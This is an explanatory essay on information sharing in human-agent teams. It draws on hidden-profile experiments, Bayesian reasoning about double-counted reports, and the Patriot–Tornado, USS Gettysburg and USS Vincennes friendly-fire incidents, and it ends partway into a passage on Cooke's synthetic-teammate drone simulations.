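# Human-agent teams with unequal information: letting each partner question the other's sources

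## Who knows what in a team of people and machines, and why sources matter

A human-agent team, also called a human-autonomy team, is a group in which people and machines depend on one another's work to reach a shared goal. The agent is software or a robot that senses, judges or acts with some independence, such as a program that flies a drone or a model that reads X-rays. In an older arrangement, supervisory control, a person assigns tasks to machines and then watches over them. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) presents a method for designing robots that work alongside people. It argues that assigning tasks is not enough, because in close collaboration much of the work is joint and what one partner does depends on what the other is doing.

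Johnson and colleagues call that relation interdependence, and one of their examples is a blind person with a guide dog. The person relies on the dog to find a safe way. This creates a second dependence, since the dog needs the person to tell it where they are going. The researchers also separate hard dependencies, without which the joint task fails, from soft ones, which only offer a chance to do it better. Much of what partners tell each other is soft in this sense. For example, a driver who doesn't hear about a traffic jam will still get home, but later.

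Partners in such teams seldom have the same evidence. When each has some that the other lacks, the team works with asymmetric information. For example, a navigation app receives live speeds from thousands of phones, but the driver has just seen a policeman put cones across a bridge that the app will keep routing cars over for another ten minutes. The same happens in aviation when a pilot flies with an uncrewed escort aircraft. The escort's radar detects an aircraft 80 kilometres ahead, far beyond what the pilot can see. Fifteen minutes earlier, the pilot heard on the radio that an airliner with electrical trouble had turned back along that route. Neither piece of information helps much to identify the aircraft until someone combines the two.

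Rastogi, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making*, write unequal information as $X_H \neq X_M$, meaning that the human and the machine-learning model have access to different features of a case. This is partly because some information is hard to turn into data. For example, a judge learns things about a defendant in person that the court's database does not record.

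The information gap is also a reason to build such teams, because two partners with different evidence might do better together than either would alone, a result researchers call complementarity. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) defines it as the team having a smaller error over a set of past cases than either the human or the agent. A team can meet this definition and still perform poorly if both partners are poor judges. A more modest aim is appropriate reliance, which means following the partner when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Appropriate reliance only involves choosing between two finished answers, whereas partners who exchange information may arrive at a third.

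Ferrario and colleagues concede that complementarity remains hard to achieve in practice. A committee working for the US Air Force Research Laboratory judged in the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2021) that teams will not outperform their individual members unless people can understand and predict the AI system, trust it to the right degree, make accurate decisions from its input, and control it in time. People find it hard to make accurate decisions from someone else's input when they cannot find out what it is based on.

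### How groups of people handle scattered knowledge

Team members don't each need to know everything if they know whom to ask. The psychologist Daniel Wegner named this transactive memory in the 1980s. It combines what each member knows with the group's knowledge of who knows what. For example, one partner in a couple might keep track of the tax papers and the other the children's vaccinations, and each asks the other for what they don't know.

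In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale gave small groups a crime to solve. When every member had all the clues, groups of strangers were the most likely to name the right suspect. When some critical clues were each held by only one member, groups that included people who knew one another did best. The strangers had combined their opinions, while the acquaintances had pooled their information. This is indirect support for the idea that groups benefit from knowing who knows what, because knowing a colleague is not the same as knowing what she knows. Keeping track of what an agent can detect is probably harder than keeping track of what a person knows, since a software update can change the agent's abilities overnight.

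Asking also requires that both sides mean the same thing by the question. The linguist Herbert Clark argued in *Common ground* (1996) that people act jointly only on information they think the others share. This common ground needs constant upkeep, which Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in communication*, call grounding. People in a conversation try to establish that the listener has understood the speaker, and they do it differently face to face, in a letter or in a call to directory assistance. For example, a controller who warns a pilot of traffic at two o'clock waits for the pilot to report it in sight. Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004), in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, connect common ground to coordination more broadly, because partners who share it can predict each other's attitudes and actions. But grounding checks only that a message was understood,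 so two partners can share common ground about a claim that is false or that came from a source neither of them would trust.

### The hidden profile

A hidden profile is a group task in which members can find the right answer only by pooling facts that each holds alone. Psychologists have used such tasks for four decades, and recent studies such as *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents* (2025) use them with AI agents.

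*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) reports the original experiment, which is still the clearest. Students at Miami University read about three invented candidates for student body president, stated a preference in private, and then met in groups of four to choose one. The complete file held 16 facts about each candidate. Candidate A was the best by design, with eight good points, four neutral and four bad, while B and C each had four good, eight neutral and four bad. In 18 groups every member read the complete file.

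In 21 other groups, each member read only part of the file. Everyone saw all four of A's bad points but only two of A's eight good ones, with a different two for each member. Everyone also saw all four of B's good points but only one of the bad ones. A student reasoning sensibly from these facts would lean towards B. Together, though, the members of each group had every fact in the file, and they could have recovered all of it if each had shared what they had read. The experimenters had told them that the others might have facts they lacked.

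Of the groups with complete files, 83% chose A, compared with only 18% of the 38 groups with divided files. Those 38 included groups from a second version of the Stasser and Titus experiment, in which half of each group had reason to lean towards B and half towards C. Discussion did not correct members' initial leanings. In the 21 groups whose files favoured B, support for B rose from 61% of members before discussion to 75% afterwards. Of the 56 groups that reached a decision, 52 chose a candidate who had at least as many supporters as any other before discussion began.

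Stasser and Titus give two reasons why facts known to only one member can go unmentioned even when nobody is hiding them. People recall and argue for what supports the choice they already favour. A fact is also more likely to come up when more people have read it. If each reader has a 40% chance of mentioning a fact, independently of the others, a fact known to all four members has an 87% chance of coming up (1 − 0.6⁴), compared with 40% for a fact known to only one.

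They had expected the split groups to do better because arguments between B's and C's supporters would reveal A's merits, but only 12% of those groups chose A. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, in *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, later studied 135 groups of three and found that disagreement before the discussion did help. Disagreement can presumably make people ask for reasons, which matter because they contain the private facts. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, found that the quality of a group's decision depended only on how much unshared information it discussed, although the groups spent more of their discussion on what everybody already knew.

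*Information Sharing and Team Performance* (Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, 2009) combined 72 studies with 4,795 groups and about 17,000 people. Team performance correlated at 0.50 with sharing facts that only one member held, a strong link for this kind of research, and at 0.32 with talking openly in general, regardless of who knew what beforehand. Lu and colleagues pooled 65 hidden-profile studies, in which the facts needed for the best decision are split among members. According to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, they found that these groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had all the facts.

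Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch found that team members share more information when they are alike, when each could have reached the right answer alone, and when everybody already knows the facts, so the teams with the most to gain from sharing do it least. The finding comes entirely from groups of people, but it is a warning for human-agent teams, because a person and an agent are about as unalike as two teammates can be. Software has no urge to win an argument, but it may still never bring up the one fact its partner needs, because no designer thought to have it do so. Structured discussion seems to help human groups, which shared more when, for instance, they were told to go through all the information before deciding.

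### What an agent has to show

Engineers who build machine partners also address scattered knowledge. Johnson and colleagues argue from interdependence that an agent must be observable, predictable and directable. An observable agent lets its partners see its status, its intentions and what it knows. A predictable agent behaves regularly enough for others to plan around it. A directable agent can take instructions during the work and, in the fuller version of this requirement, give them too. The guide dog is again a fair example, since its handler can feel through the harness what it is doing, count on it to stop at kerbs, and tell it to turn left.

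An agent's degree of observability is usually called transparency, meaning how much it shows of its state, reasons, forecasts and uncertainty. It also matters who starts the exchange. A partner can push information by giving it unasked, as when a warning lights up on a display, or pull it by asking. Both failed in the 1985 experiment because the students neither volunteered enough of their private facts nor drew out those of their neighbours.

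An agent could meet the three requirements fairly well and still leave its partner unable to check the evidence behind its conclusions. Suppose it displays an aircraft as hostile with 90% confidence, behaves as it did yesterday, and obeys every command. The crew can see its conclusion but may have no way to find out whether the 90% rests on two radars or on one radar whose report came in twice.

### One report or two

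The provenance of a piece of information is the record of where it came from, when, and who handled it. In air defence, that information is typically a track, which is a system's running record of one detected object's position, movement and presumed identity. Ships, aircraft and command posts exchange sensor data and tracks over networks called datalinks, so a crew can receive the same observation by more than one path.

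How much this matters is easiest to calculate using odds. Suppose that, based on experience, a given track has a 10% chance of being hostile. That is one hostile aircraft for every nine friendly ones, or odds of 1 to 9. A sensor then reports the track as hostile, and such a report is nine times as likely for a hostile aircraft as for a friendly one. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, we multiply the odds by nine and get 9 to 9, or even odds.

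| What the crew has received | Odds, hostile to friendly | Chance that the track is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| No report yet | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| One sensor report | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| A second, independent report of equal strength | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| The first report again, relayed over a datalink | 1 to 1 | 50% |

An example shows why the last two rows differ. Of 2,000 tracked aircraft, 200 are hostile and 1,800 are friendly. A sensor reports "hostile" for 90% of the hostile aircraft and, wrongly, for 10% of the friendly ones. It flags 180 of each, so a flagged aircraft is equally likely to be hostile or friendly. A second sensor, which has the same error rates but errs independently, then checks those 360 aircraft. It flags 162 of the hostile ones and only 18 of the friendly ones, so an aircraft flagged by both sensors has a 90% chance of being hostile. The improvement comes from the 162 friendly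 aircraft that the second sensor clears. A relayed copy of the first sensor's report would clear none of them, because it repeats every error of the original.

Treating the copy as a fresh observation counts the same evidence twice. The crew is then 90% confident when the evidence supports only 50%, and a second relayed copy would raise the odds to 81 to 1, or almost 99%, all from a single look by one sensor. Two reports are independent if, for an aircraft of given identity, hostile or friendly, an error in one makes an error in the other no more likely. Two radars of the same model are separate sources, but they are not independent if the same coastline causes errors in both. The second radar's report should then multiply the odds by something between one and nine. Such partial overlap is common, and researchers on clinical AI have modelled it formally.

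People double-count evidence even without a datalink. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives the example of three people who must decide whether a suspect is guilty. All three know the same two incriminating facts, and each also knows one exonerating fact that the others do not. Each therefore leans towards guilty, and anyone who adds up the three opinions as if they were independent will convict, because this counts the two incriminating facts three times. Together, the three people know two incriminating facts and three exonerating ones. This is both a hidden profile and a case of double counting, and the remedy for both is to ask each person what their opinion is based on. Repetition during discussion makes the problem worse. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* links the failure of such groups to people's failure to correct for some arguments merely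 being repeated more often.

Suppose the crew cannot tell whether the second report is a copy, and half of all second reports are relays, equally often for hostile and friendly aircraft. Of the 360 flagged tracks, 90 hostile and 90 friendly ones then get a relay, which always agrees with the first report. The other 180 get a true second look, which again flags 81 hostile aircraft and 9 friendly ones. In total, 270 tracks carry two matching reports, and 171 of them, or 63%, are hostile. This is lower than the 70% the crew might have guessed by taking the midpoint between 50% for relays and 90% for matching true second looks. The figure is lower because agreement is a sign of copying, and two in three matching pairs are relays, although relays made up only half of the second reports.

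A crew stuck at 63% has a poor basis for acting. If it treats a track as hostile only at 80% or above, it will always hold back, including the one time in three when the second report was real and the figure should have been 90%. If it instead trusts every match between reports, two times in three it will act on a probability of only 50%. Learning where the second report came from moves the crew to either 90% or 50% without any new observation of the aircraft, and in both cases it knows what to do.

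### Four questions to put to a claim

Independence is one of four things worth asking about any claim that a teammate passes on.

The simplest question about a report is where it came from, including who or what made the observation and who passed it on. The answer often determines whether two reports are independent, so a system that keeps no record of origin usually can't establish independence either. Some systems merge incoming reports into one track, and if the software discards the original reports as it merges them, a partner who later questions the track can't recover them.

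The age of a report also matters. An aircraft flying at 900 kilometres an hour covers 150 kilometres in ten minutes, so a position that was exact when the radar measured it can be useless by the time a commander reads it. A relay adds delay as well as duplication, and a display that labels a report with its arrival time will make an old observation look new.

The third is independence, discussed above. The fourth is reliability, or how often the source is right in conditions like the present ones. In the example, if bad weather raises the sensor's false alarms from 10% of friendly aircraft to 45%, a report of "hostile" is only twice as likely for a hostile aircraft as for a friendly one, instead of nine times. The report then raises the chance that the aircraft is hostile from 10% to 18%, instead of to 50%. Reliability also matters when an answer is missing. IFF (identification friend or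 foe) is a coded radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer. Silence is strong evidence that an aircraft isn't friendly only where friendly transponders seldom fail.

A good answer to one question about a report does not guarantee good answers to the others. A report can be recent, come from an excellent radar, and have a known origin, yet still be the same report the crew read a minute ago.

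All four apply in both directions, because the agent also takes in claims from people, and those claims have sources too. Suppose the escort aircraft's software marks the track ahead as hostile and asks the pilot to confirm. The pilot sees the hostile symbol that the software has just drawn on the display, and confirms. If the software treats this as a second opinion, it counts its own judgment twice. An agent that could ask "did you see it yourself?" would learn that nobody had, and one that could also ask what the pilot had heard might learn about the airliner that turned back.

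## Air-defence crews who could not check what a track rested on

In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. In 2003 a US Army Patriot missile battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado jet and killed its crew of two. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18F that was about to land on the carrier the cruiser was protecting. In all three cases people decided to fire, but they were looking at tracks that software had put together. The software was the agent in these teams and handled the radar and identification signals, while the crews knew, or could have known, things that no sensor had picked up.

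### How a track gets its label

An air-defence radar measures an object's position repeatedly, and software works out the object's height, speed and course from the changes. This movement can indicate what the object is. For example, an anti-radiation missile homes in on a radar's signal, so it flies straight at the radar that is tracking it. *Preventing "Fratricide"* (MIT Technology Review, 2005) explains that a Patriot's computers use altitude, speed and trajectory to tell planes from missiles and one type of missile from another. The operators see the resulting classification as an icon on a screen.

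IFF sends a query, and the software attaches any reply to a track at the place the reply seems to have come from. The query has several versions, called modes, and some need the right codes at both ends.

A missing reply may mean that the object is hostile, but it may also mean that a friendly transponder has broken down, that the ship's own equipment has failed to show the reply, or that nobody loaded the codes. All three innocent explanations come up in the cases below, and on a screen they can look the same as an enemy.

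A friendly aircraft can also broadcast its own position and identity over a datalink such as Link 16, which American forces and their allies use. The receiving software checks whether each track that arrives this way represents the same object as one of its own tracks, a step called correlation. When it finds a match, it merges the two tracks under one number. A wrong match can give one aircraft another's identity, and a missed match can leave a friendly aircraft on the screen as an unknown.

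### The Tornado and the Patriot battery

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, Tornado ZG710 was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait as the second of a pair. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its screen showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly at the battery. An identification friend or foe (IFF) query brought no answer. The crew fired in self-defence and hit the Tornado at about 18,000 feet, just after it began its descent.

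The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises a Royal Air Force board's inquiry, which found that the Patriot crew had complied with its rules of engagement. The board traced the jet's classification as a hostile missile to the criteria in the Patriot's computer, which identified such missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. The criteria were very broad because they had to cover the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world. A jet descending towards its base at the published speed and height met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and should have reflected the known threat from Iraq.

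The crew may have counted the missing reply twice. The track looked like a missile partly because there was no reply, so getting no reply when somebody queried the track did not independently confirm the missile symbol.

The battery's equipment for sending queries in Mode 4, an encrypted form of IFF, worked throughout. But the battery had no codes loaded for Mode 1, an unencrypted form that all coalition aircraft in Iraq used. The board concluded that the missing codes made the accident more likely, but it is hard to say by how much. The Tornado most likely did not reply because of a failed power supply, and a transponder without power would presumably not have replied in Mode 1 either.

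Better evidence existed elsewhere, but the crew could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery, which had voice and data links. The crew's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the board suspected that this was also why the Mode 1 codes were missing. It thought that a crew with a wider picture of the airspace would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. In *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, a master's thesis at MIT, McCarthy (2013) notes that the battery relied on a single source of identification, Mode 4, which failed. Without a data link, it could not receive an identification from a source such as an AWACS, a radar plane that tracks friendly aircraft over a wide area.

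The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. According to the Ministry of Defence, the US Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training focused on generic threats and neglected the specific threats in Iraq and how to recognise false alarms. If the crew had held its fire, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting made sense only if the missile wasn't real, and the crew had no way to check.

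#### What the Tornado's crew did not know

The two men in the Tornado did not know whether their IFF was answering queries, either. Ground staff had checked the aircraft's Mode 4 equipment before engine start and found it working. A British missile unit that regularly checked the IFF of departing aircraft logged no fault. In flight, the navigator checked the IFF switches at the right times. But the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any IFF query during the mission.

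None of these checks established that the transponder was replying in flight. The equipment could have failed at any time after the ground test, and the switch positions showed only how the navigator had set it. Certain power failures produced no warning in the cockpit, so a failed transponder could look like a working one. Crews had procedures for returning with a failed IFF but could use them only if they knew about the failure, and the board found the written instructions misleading.

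The head of RAF Strike Command, who reviewed the inquiry, also recommended that every aircraft exchange an IFF query and reply with a control authority after take-off, and that the cockpit warning come on for every kind of failure. The exchange would let a crew check with the only people who can know whether its transponder is answering.

#### The Defense Science Board's findings

A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, examined how the Patriot performed in the war. Besides the Tornado, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 in early April, killing its pilot, Nathan White. In a third incident, an American jet fired on a Patriot radar.

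The task force found that IFF had performed very poorly and that batteries had little contact with other systems, such as the AWACS planes that could have told them to hold their fire. A battery "can be very much alone", MIT Technology Review quotes the task force as saying. The task force also criticised the Patriot's displays, software and way of working, which were largely automatic because the designers had prepared for heavy missile attacks. It wanted operators to have more involvement and control.

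The army already knew about the poor IFF performance. According to McCarthy's summary, Mode 4 had done badly in many training exercises, and no one had produced a robust fix. The task force called the problem "not exactly a surprise" in a passage quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*.

Heavy missile attacks never came. Over 30 days, coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights and Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles, which the task force put at 4,000 friendly aircraft for every enemy one. Suppose those are the starting odds, a friendly aircraft fails to answer one IFF query in 100, and a missile never answers. Silence then raises the odds that a track is an enemy from 1:4,000 to 1:40, so a silent track would still be friendly about 98% of the time. The crew couldn't have known the starting ratio, which analysts worked out after the war. The Tornado was also flying rather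 like a missile, which should raise the odds further, but the criteria were so loose that an ordinary approach to an airfield could meet them, so the flight profile added less evidence than the symbol suggested.

It is less clear that more operator control would have saved the Tornado. The crew itself decided to launch, but it had nothing on which to base a different decision. A person with full control of the battery, but with the same symbol and one minute to decide, might well have done the same. Control would have helped more if combined with a link to headquarters.

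The full report is classified, as SpaceNews noted, and outsiders have offered theories. Theodore Postol, an MIT physicist and long-standing critic of the Patriot, suggested to MIT Technology Review that batteries had picked up one another's radar signals, produced false targets and matched these to real aircraft. If he is right, two batteries that agreed about a track might not have been independent. The RAF board's explanation for the Tornado does not depend on such interference, because the aircraft's real flight path met the criteria. Raytheon, which makes the Patriot, pointed to combat identification and situational awareness, the two shortfalls that went beyond its own product.

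### Friendly jets that appeared as unknown contacts

The cruiser USS Gettysburg had far more equipment than the Patriot battery and could communicate with a whole carrier strike group. In the early hours of 22 December 2024, it was in the Red Sea, in charge of air defence for the group around the carrier Harry S. Truman. The group had just carried out air strikes in Yemen, and Houthi forces there had responded with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles. Within about a minute, Gettysburg fired two missiles at two F/A-18F Super Hornets returning to the carrier.

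The crew of the first jet saw the missile turn towards them and ejected just before it hit. The second jet's crew nearly ejected too, but the missile's motor burned out and it passed one or two plane lengths behind them. The ship also tracked a third Super Hornet as a possible threat but did not fire at it.

The Navy published its investigation in December 2025, with many of the conclusions blacked out. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* gives the fullest account of the equipment. The ship had lost Link 16 many times in the preceding days and hours, and IFF had failed intermittently. Sometimes the replies on the screen were stale, presumably meaning that they stayed there after the aircraft had moved on. Sometimes replies in Mode 5, a newer encrypted mode, didn't appear at all. At other times the system failed to match replies with the tracks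 from a network that pools radar data from several ships and aircraft.

Other sources were also weak that night. The cruiser had reduced its main radar's coverage so a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing. An E-2D, the Navy's carrier-based radar plane, was overhead but had trouble with its radar.

According to The Washington Times (2025), the watch in the ship's combat information centre had changed while the jets were on their way back, and the new operators did not know about the IFF malfunction. Crew members had not properly reported the failures up the chain of command. Air Force Times quotes the investigators as blaming "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working. Observers on the cruiser also thought that all the friendly aircraft had landed. The two Super Hornets were labelled "unknown" instead of "friendly".

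An operator who trusts the IFF display assumes that an unknown contact had its chance to identify itself and didn't. How strongly a blank, meaning no displayed reply, suggests a missile depends on how reliably the display shows replies from friendly aircraft. If it shows replies from 99 in 100 of them, a missile is 100 times as likely as a friendly jet to produce a blank, but if it loses one reply in three, a missile is only three times as likely to produce one. The operators were treating blanks from an unreliable display as if the display were reliable. Colleagues who had just gone off watch, or at least others on the ship, had seen the system fail and could have corrected them.

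#### Evidence that nobody used

The investigators did not accept the faults as an excuse. According to The Washington Times, they found "multiple data points" that should have marked the contacts as friendly. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes their judgment that watchstanders across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shooting. The investigators held the commanding officer responsible because his decision was wrong given all the information available to him. They also found that he had lost track of the situation and that his team could not help him regain it.

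Planning could have supplied some of the missing knowledge, because an operator who knows which jets should be returning has a source that does not depend on any radio signal. But Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group and had taken no part in planning the strikes. According to Air Force Times, the air wing's briefing on air defence didn't reach every unit involved. The captain was surprised when commanders reassigned strike aircraft to defend the group against drones and missiles, and he called his superiors to object.

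Elsewhere in the strike group, at 11:25 p.m. Greenwich time, the legal officer noticed blue tracks, the colour for friendly forces, on what others had identified as a cruise missile. Then somebody called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The group's battle watch captain did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. The War Zone adds that people ignored or didn't hear calls to stop firing, and that aircrews got conflicting information from the carrier and the cruiser. This resembles a hidden profile, although the person with the crucial fact sometimes spoke up.

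The Navy's summary, in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists three contributing causes: a lack of integrated training, a lack of cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for colleagues stepping in firmly when someone makes a mistake. The summary of this incident does not mention IFF or Link 16.

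The watch team's behaviour does not seem to have been the whole problem, since the software needed so much work afterwards. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem was not specific to Gettysburg or even to cruisers, and another said that the service had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown on fixing deficiencies in Aegis, the combat system on these ships. The Navy also started 15 training initiatives. Still, a crew that knew its IFF was unreliable could have asked the carrier about the contacts before firing, even with the same equipment.

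Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, took some of the blame. When he signed off on the investigation, he wrote that he had failed to assess the strike group's accumulated risk, and that an accurate assessment would have inspired "a questioning attitude".

### The captain's question about track 4474

On USS Vincennes the captain did ask about the track. Whether he got an answer about the right aircraft is still in dispute.

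On 3 July 1988 the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military aircraft also used. Its scheduled route to Dubai led towards the cruiser. Members of the crew came to believe that the airliner was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them, but it was climbing the whole time. The ship's missiles hit it at 13,500 feet, eight nautical miles away.

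*Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992), a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, compares the two main explanations, one from the Navy's investigation under Rear Admiral William Fogarty and the other from the ship's captain, Will Rogers, whom Dotterway interviewed several times.

The two sides largely agree on how the crew came to identify the airliner as an F-14. An operator selected the track on his console as the aircraft left Bandar Abbas and left it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol moved towards the ship with the aircraft, but the small area from which his console was reading IFF replies stayed near the airfield. A military aircraft on the ground there could therefore have answered in Mode II, and the console would have shown the answer as if the airliner had sent it. Atmospheric conditions that day let such signals travel unusually far.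 The recorded data contained no Mode II reply from the airliner, which was transmitting only in Mode III, a mode any aircraft can use. Asking where the reply had come from would have exposed the error, but the crew passed on the identification without that detail.

The altitude is the disputed part. Aegis recorded a steady climb, yet several people in the combat information centre remembered reports of a descent.

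Rogers attributes this to a change of track number. Each unit on the datalink had a block of four-digit numbers to assign to new contacts. Vincennes detected the airliner and numbered it 4474. The frigate USS Sides detected it at almost the same time and, after first trying another wrong number, entered it as 4131. The Aegis software recognised the two tracks as one object and adopted 4131 for both, which freed 4474 for reuse. This was normal behaviour, but the operators received no alert about the switch.

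Meanwhile the destroyer USS Spruance, in the Gulf of Oman, had given the number 4474 to an A-6, an American attack aircraft that was descending and speeding up. The British ship HMS Manchester then joined Vincennes's datalink and brought this track with it. As the airliner came within about 20 nautical miles, Rogers asked what 4474 was doing. Somebody typed the number into a console instead of selecting the airliner's symbol. The console returned the A-6's data, and Rogers heard that the contact was descending from 12,000 feet at 459 knots.

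The ship's recordings give this story some support. They show that at 10:22 a fire-control console selected a track 4474 for five seconds.

| At 10:22 local time | Flight 655, by then track 4131 | Track 4474 on the fire-control console |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from Vincennes | 20 nautical miles | 110 nautical miles |
| Bearing | 025° | 139° |
| Altitude | 10,000 feet | 11,900 feet |
| Speed | 360 knots | 448 knots |

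These are clearly two aircraft. Dotterway reaches the same conclusion with statistics. In the system data, altitude and distance are only weakly correlated (−0.293) with the 4474 entry included, but almost perfectly correlated (−0.997) without it. This adds little to the evidence in the table, because removing a single outlier would strengthen almost any such correlation. The recording shows that an operator called up the wrong aircraft under the airliner's old number, but not that the captain heard the result, or that he would have held his fire if he had heard the right one.

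Dotterway accepts Rogers's account and thinks stress mattered less than the Navy had concluded. Rogers himself called the track number just one piece of the puzzle. Fogarty's team gave a different explanation, based on advice from Navy medical experts on combat stress. The experts thought an operator who was convinced that the track was an F-14 might have unconsciously distorted the data to fit, which they called "scenario fulfillment". The team also considered a simpler slip, in which somebody read out falling distances and others heard them as falling altitudes. Fogarty told the Senate that his investigators could not satisfactorily reconcile the reports of descent with the data.

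Rogers's account fits poorly with the finding by Fogarty's team that the captain received correct distance and altitude figures until the airliner was about 15 nautical miles away. Rogers puts the wrong answer at around 20. He also had an obvious interest in blaming the system, and Dotterway wrote her description of the track numbers in coordination with him. But stress is also a convenient explanation for an institution, and it doesn't account for the five seconds on the fire-control console. Perhaps the most likely reading is that the number confusion occurred and was one of several sources of the false reports.

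Even a correct altitude might not have saved the airliner. Senator John Glenn listed six considerations that Rogers could neither control nor discount, and altitude was not one of them. The ship was in a gun battle, the contact had left a military airfield, it was closing on the ship, it emitted no telltale radar signals, it didn't answer warnings, and Rogers had less than five minutes. The lack of an answer was weaker evidence than it looked. Fogarty's team found that the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were for, so an airliner's pilot could have heard one without knowing it was meant for him.

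Rogers also had approval to engage from his superior, the commander of the joint task force in the region, who told the ship to warn the aircraft first. The commander had no real-time data link and couldn't check the track himself. He relied on reports from Vincennes and on his confidence in Rogers and in Aegis, though his approval may have looked like a second opinion.

### What a better interface could have changed

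The easiest fix in these three cases would have been a warning light in the Tornado's cockpit showing that the transponder had failed. The aircrew could then have followed existing procedures long before anyone had to make a decision within a minute. On the ground, a display could have listed the basis for the missile symbol, for instance a matching flight profile, no Mode 4 reply, no Mode 1 codes and no datalink. The air-defence crew would then have seen how weak the evidence was. This alone probably would not have stopped the launch, because the crew's training and rules favoured firing.

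Gettysburg needed a display that showed the age of each IFF reply and whether the IFF system was working. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) reports, at second hand, that the identification systems broke down an average of 11 times a day. If that is right, operators would soon have stopped noticing fault warnings, and a proper handover between watches might have helped more.

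The remedy for Vincennes depends on whose account is right. Aegis gave every contact an internal number that stayed the same from first detection to the missile's impact, but operators couldn't see it. If Rogers is right, showing that number or alerting the crew when the displayed number changed would have made sure his question still referred to the airliner, but neither would have helped if the operators misread correct figures under stress. An arrow on the large shared screen showing whether a contact was climbing or descending would have been useful on either account, since altitude appeared only on individual consoles.

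| Case | What displays or alerts could have changed | What rules, training and time decided |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | The aircrew's ignorance of its dead transponder; the battery crew's view of what the symbol rested on | Broad criteria, permission to fire in self-defence while cut off, training to trust the system, one minute |
| Gettysburg and F/A-18F, 2024 | Stale replies and hidden faults that looked like normal operation | Little time with the strike group, a poor handover, no firm intervention by colleagues |
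| Vincennes and Flight 655, 1988 | The IFF reply from the airfield; possibly the reused track number | A gun battle, ambiguous warnings, less than five minutes |

The Patriot crew could query only the aircraft, by IFF, and had no practical way to ask how reliable the symbol was or to find independent evidence in the time available. Gettysburg's watchstanders could have asked how old and how reliable their IFF picture was, and according to the investigators, the answers would have been enough to prevent the shooting. On Vincennes, nobody traced the origin of the Mode II reply, and when the captain asked about the track, he may have received accurate information about the wrong aircraft.

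## A drone crew with a software pilot

An accident inquiry can establish that a fact never reached the person who needed it, but it covers only one crew on one occasion. To learn how often this happens, and whether a different teammate would change that, researchers need many crews doing the same job. Nancy Cooke, a professor of human systems engineering at Arizona State University, has used one such job since the late 1990s. In it, three people, or two people and a software agent, fly a simulated drone and photograph targets on the ground. *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) describes what happened when software built by the Air Force Research Laboratory served as the pilot.

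### What each seat knows

The navigator has the map and the flight plan, which lists the waypoints the drone must pass, the targets among them, and the speed and altitude limits. The pilot has the flight controls. The photographer has the camera and knows the height and speed each photograph needs. They communicate only by text message. A mission lasts up to 40 minutes and usually has 11 or 12 targets.

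Suppose the next target is a waypoint called H-area, and the camera needs the drone above 3,000 feet there. The pilot is flying at 2,500 feet and has to learn the target from the navigator and the minimum height from the photographer. Without the photographer's message, the drone would arrive too low for a usable picture. After taking the picture, only the photographer knows whether it is good enough for the crew to move on. Cooke and her colleagues call the full sequence information, negotiation and feedback. The navigator informs the pilot, the pilot and photographer agree on height and speed, and the photographer reports the result.

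These are hard dependencies in Johnson and colleagues' sense, which makes the task easier in one respect than a hidden profile. A group of students could choose the wrong candidate without realizing they lacked facts, but a pilot notices at once when the destination is missing. Each crew member's seat also determines what they know, so the crew has little need to build up a transactive memory. The difficulty is getting each fact across in time. In an earlier trial with all-human crews, recipients took 10.5 seconds on average to open a text message, and crews with shorter delays tended to score higher.

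### Interactive team cognition

These experiments led Cooke and her colleagues to a theory they call interactive team cognition. In this theory, a team's thinking is its interaction, meaning who tells whom what, and when, while in other theories, it is what the members know. Cooke's group argues that a crew can have all the necessary knowledge, properly divided among its members, and still fail because nobody passes it on.

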